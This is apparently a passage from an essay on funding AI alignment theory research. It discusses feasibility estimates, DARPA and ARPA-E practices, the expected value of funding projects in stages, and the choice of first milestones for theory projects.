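AI progress can also make a project more feasible. Resolution argues that ambitious theory deserves funding now because the leading models have become capable of real theoretical progress. It adds that theorists have more sources of ground truth than researchers who try to raise a score in experiments. A proof is the clearest example, since a computer can check it.

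Two mathematical results from autumn 2026 support the first part of this argument. On 6 October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply integers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. Many researchers had believed this was impossible. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. According to Andreas Maier's account, decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2.

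For a funder, this changes the estimates for execution and timing much more than the estimate for the method. Proposal A from the first section was 6% feasible (0.2 for the method × 0.6 for the team × 0.5 for the timing). Suppose AI raises the second number to 0.9 and the third to 0.8. Then

feasibility = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144, or 14.4%.

Feasibility has more than doubled, but it can't exceed 20% unless the method itself looks more promising, however good AI becomes at proving things. The matrix result shows why. Reviewers in 2025 might well have liked a proposal to prove that the exponent is 2, but no team could have succeeded, because the statement was false.

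Alignment theory is harder in another way, because theorists often have to decide which statement would matter for a real AI system. The matrix problem came with an exact statement that mathematicians already cared about. A model could prove that a training method is safe under certain assumptions without anyone knowing whether real training satisfies them. AI may also help test those assumptions, but a proof checker won't show whether they are the right ones.

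Faster theorem proving may not help with timing as much as the example suggests, because the same progress also speeds up AI development. Resolution says superintelligence might arrive within a few years. If theory moves three times as fast but the deadline comes three times as soon, the chance of finishing in time hardly changes. A reviewer should estimate the two speeds together.

Funders should also revisit old rejections. A fund that rejected a theory proposal in 2024 because the proofs would take ten years has reason to ask the applicant how long they would take now. Finding such cases is simple only if reviewers recorded why they thought each project infeasible, because nobody can tell from a low overall score whether a rejection is out of date.

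### Questions from DARPA and evidence from ARPA-E

DARPA, the American defence research agency, asks people who propose projects to answer questions that George Heilmeier, its director in the mid-1970s, drew up. What are you trying to do, in plain words? How do people do it today, and what are the limits? What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? Who cares? What are the risks, how much will it cost, and how long will it take? What are the midterm and final exams?

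None of these questions is about the applicant's standing. The ones about novelty and risk prompt the applicant to make the case for the method, and the midterm exam gives the funder a planned point at which it can stop funding. But in AI, an answer about how people do something today can be out of date within months. An alignment fund could repeat that question at every stage and ask, more specifically, what a competent team could now do with public models and no grant.

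ARPA-E, the American energy research agency modelled on DARPA, lets its programme directors rewrite a project's milestones, change its budget or deadline, or end it early. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) draws on the agency's internal records to describe how directors use these powers on running projects. The study is much better evidence that directors use the powers than that projects do better as a result. Directors are likely to intervene where they see trouble, so simply comparing projects with and without interventions could make helpful interventions look harmful.

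Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E's directors tended to favour proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer rated them highly. Choosing by average score would have put many of these proposals at a disadvantage. Perhaps directors are willing to take these risks because they can stop a project later, but the pattern could equally reflect the kind of people who become directors.

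Being able to stop a grant for any good reason protects a funder against more risks than the conditions on most alignment grants do. The Alignment Project's milestone payments and the conditions on Resolution's grant guard mainly against poor execution. An active programme director can also respond when a new model makes half the project unnecessary or a harder target possible. But much then depends on one person, who may lose interest in a project or dislike its leader. Before ending a grant, a director should have to write down what has changed since the award and get a second person to agree.

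### What a first stage is worth

Suppose a project costs £10 million and has a 10% chance of success. The funder can commit all the money now, or spend £1 million on a first stage and then decide whether to spend the other £9 million. The first stage passes 90% of projects that would succeed and 30% of those that would not. Then

chance of passing = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36

expected cost = £1 million + 0.36 × £9 million = £4.24 million

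chance of success = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or 9%.

A project that passes the first stage has a 25% chance of success (0.09 / 0.36), so the funder is much better informed at the second decision than at the first. On average, staging saves £5.76 million but lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, because the funder stops one in ten of the projects that would have succeeded. If success is worth V, that point is worth 0.01V, so staging is better when V is less than £576 million and worse when V is more.

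If there are enough good proposals, funding them in stages is better than funding them outright, however much a success is worth. With £42.4 million, a funder could start ten ambitious alignment projects in stages and expect 0.9 successes, or pay for 4.24 projects outright and expect 0.42. The £576 million threshold, above which a success is valuable enough to justify funding a project outright, assumes that the funder has no better use for the money that staging saves. Resolution predicts a great deal of new philanthropic money for AI safety. If money becomes easier to find than good projects, the threshold will matter again, since success in an ambitious alignment project could easily be worth more than £576 million.

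Delay makes staging less attractive, because staff may leave for other jobs while the funder decides, and the result comes later. If the pause cuts the remaining chance of success by a tenth, from 9% to 8.1%, staging is better only when success is worth less than about £303 million. The funder could avoid this loss by paying the team to keep working while it decides. If that costs £300,000 and prevents the whole loss, it is worth doing whenever success is worth more than about £33 million. A staged project of this kind isn't worth funding if success is worth less than £47 million, so the funder should almost always pay.

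Uncertainty about AI progress, by contrast, favours staging. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, by the end of the first stage, general models will have made the project unnecessary. The funder then continues in only 25.2% of cases, at an expected cost of about £3.27 million and with a 6.3% chance of a useful success. Committing everything at the start would cost £10 million for a 7% chance. The threshold rises from £576 million to about £962 million. Something similar happened at ARIA, where the break between stages was useful because of news from outside the project.

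### First milestones for theory

The benefit of staging depends on how well the first milestone separates projects that would succeed from those that wouldn't. The table uses the same £10 million project and £1 million first stage, leaves out delay, and varies only the milestone.

| First milestone | Passes if project would succeed | Passes if it would not | Expected cost | Chance of success | Staging is better if success is worth less than |
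|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the central idea | 90% | 30% | £4.24 million | 9% | £576 million |
| Easy for anyone | 90% | 85% | £8.70 million | 9% | £131 million |
| Very strict | 60% | 10% | £2.35 million | 6% | £191 million |

The easy milestone saves little money because nearly every project passes. The strict one saves the most but also stops four in ten of the projects that would have worked. Theory projects are especially vulnerable to being stopped wrongly, because a correct approach may have nothing to show after a year.

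The probability theorist from the previous section, whose theorem about a training method still had one unproved step, could spend the first stage on a routine lemma. But she would probably prove that lemma whether or not the larger theorem is true. Proving the missing step, or checking whether her assumptions hold even roughly in a small neural network, would be a better milestone, because failure at either should change the funder's mind.

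Failing to find a proof is hard to interpret, because the theorem may be false or merely difficult, whereas a counterexample shows that it is false. The funder should therefore ask a team to spend part of the first stage trying to refute its own central claim, which AI has made easier. If the team finds a counterexample in month four, the funder saves £9 million and other theorists learn not to pursue that claim.

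AI also makes some familiar milestones less useful. "Prove one new theorem" used to separate strong teams from weak ones fairly well. When a language model can prove a respectable theorem for almost anyone, hopeless projects pass more often, and the milestone starts to resemble the second row of the table. Milestones that connect the theorem to real systems should stay useful for longer, and so should a conversation in which the team explains why its assumptions are reasonable.

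Dalrymple proposed a looser test for ARIA's theorists. They could change direction every quarter or even every month, and ARIA would judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work and partly by subjective review. This suits early theory, where the best result may be a definition that makes someone else's proof possible. The test can also mislead, since a group may spend years building on a shared assumption that is false. At least one reviewer should come from outside the group and look only at the assumptions.

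Tying people's jobs to milestones pushes them towards work they know they can finish. HHMI's scientists, who had some freedom to fail, did more original work than similar scientists on NIH grants. A team that writes its own milestones has a strong incentive to choose routine lemmas.

For its cybersecurity projects, ARIA prefers, but does not require, what it calls a "tractability ladder", in which early targets are useful by themselves and also prepare the team for harder ones. ARIA must approve each new target. This works for software because a partly finished secure system can still protect somebody, but an unfinished proof may be useless. A theory team funded this way could easily produce a series of small theorems that never reach the question it was funded to answer.

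For theory, it works better if the funder chooses the milestone, starting from the step that reviewers doubted most, and limits what a team loses by admitting failure. In the £10 million example, the funder could promise £500,000 to wind down any project that doesn't pass, enough for the team to write up what went wrong and look for its next problem. The team would then have much less reason to hide a counterexample. Since 64% of projects don't pass, this promise adds £320,000 to the expected cost and lowers the threshold only from £576 million to £544 million.
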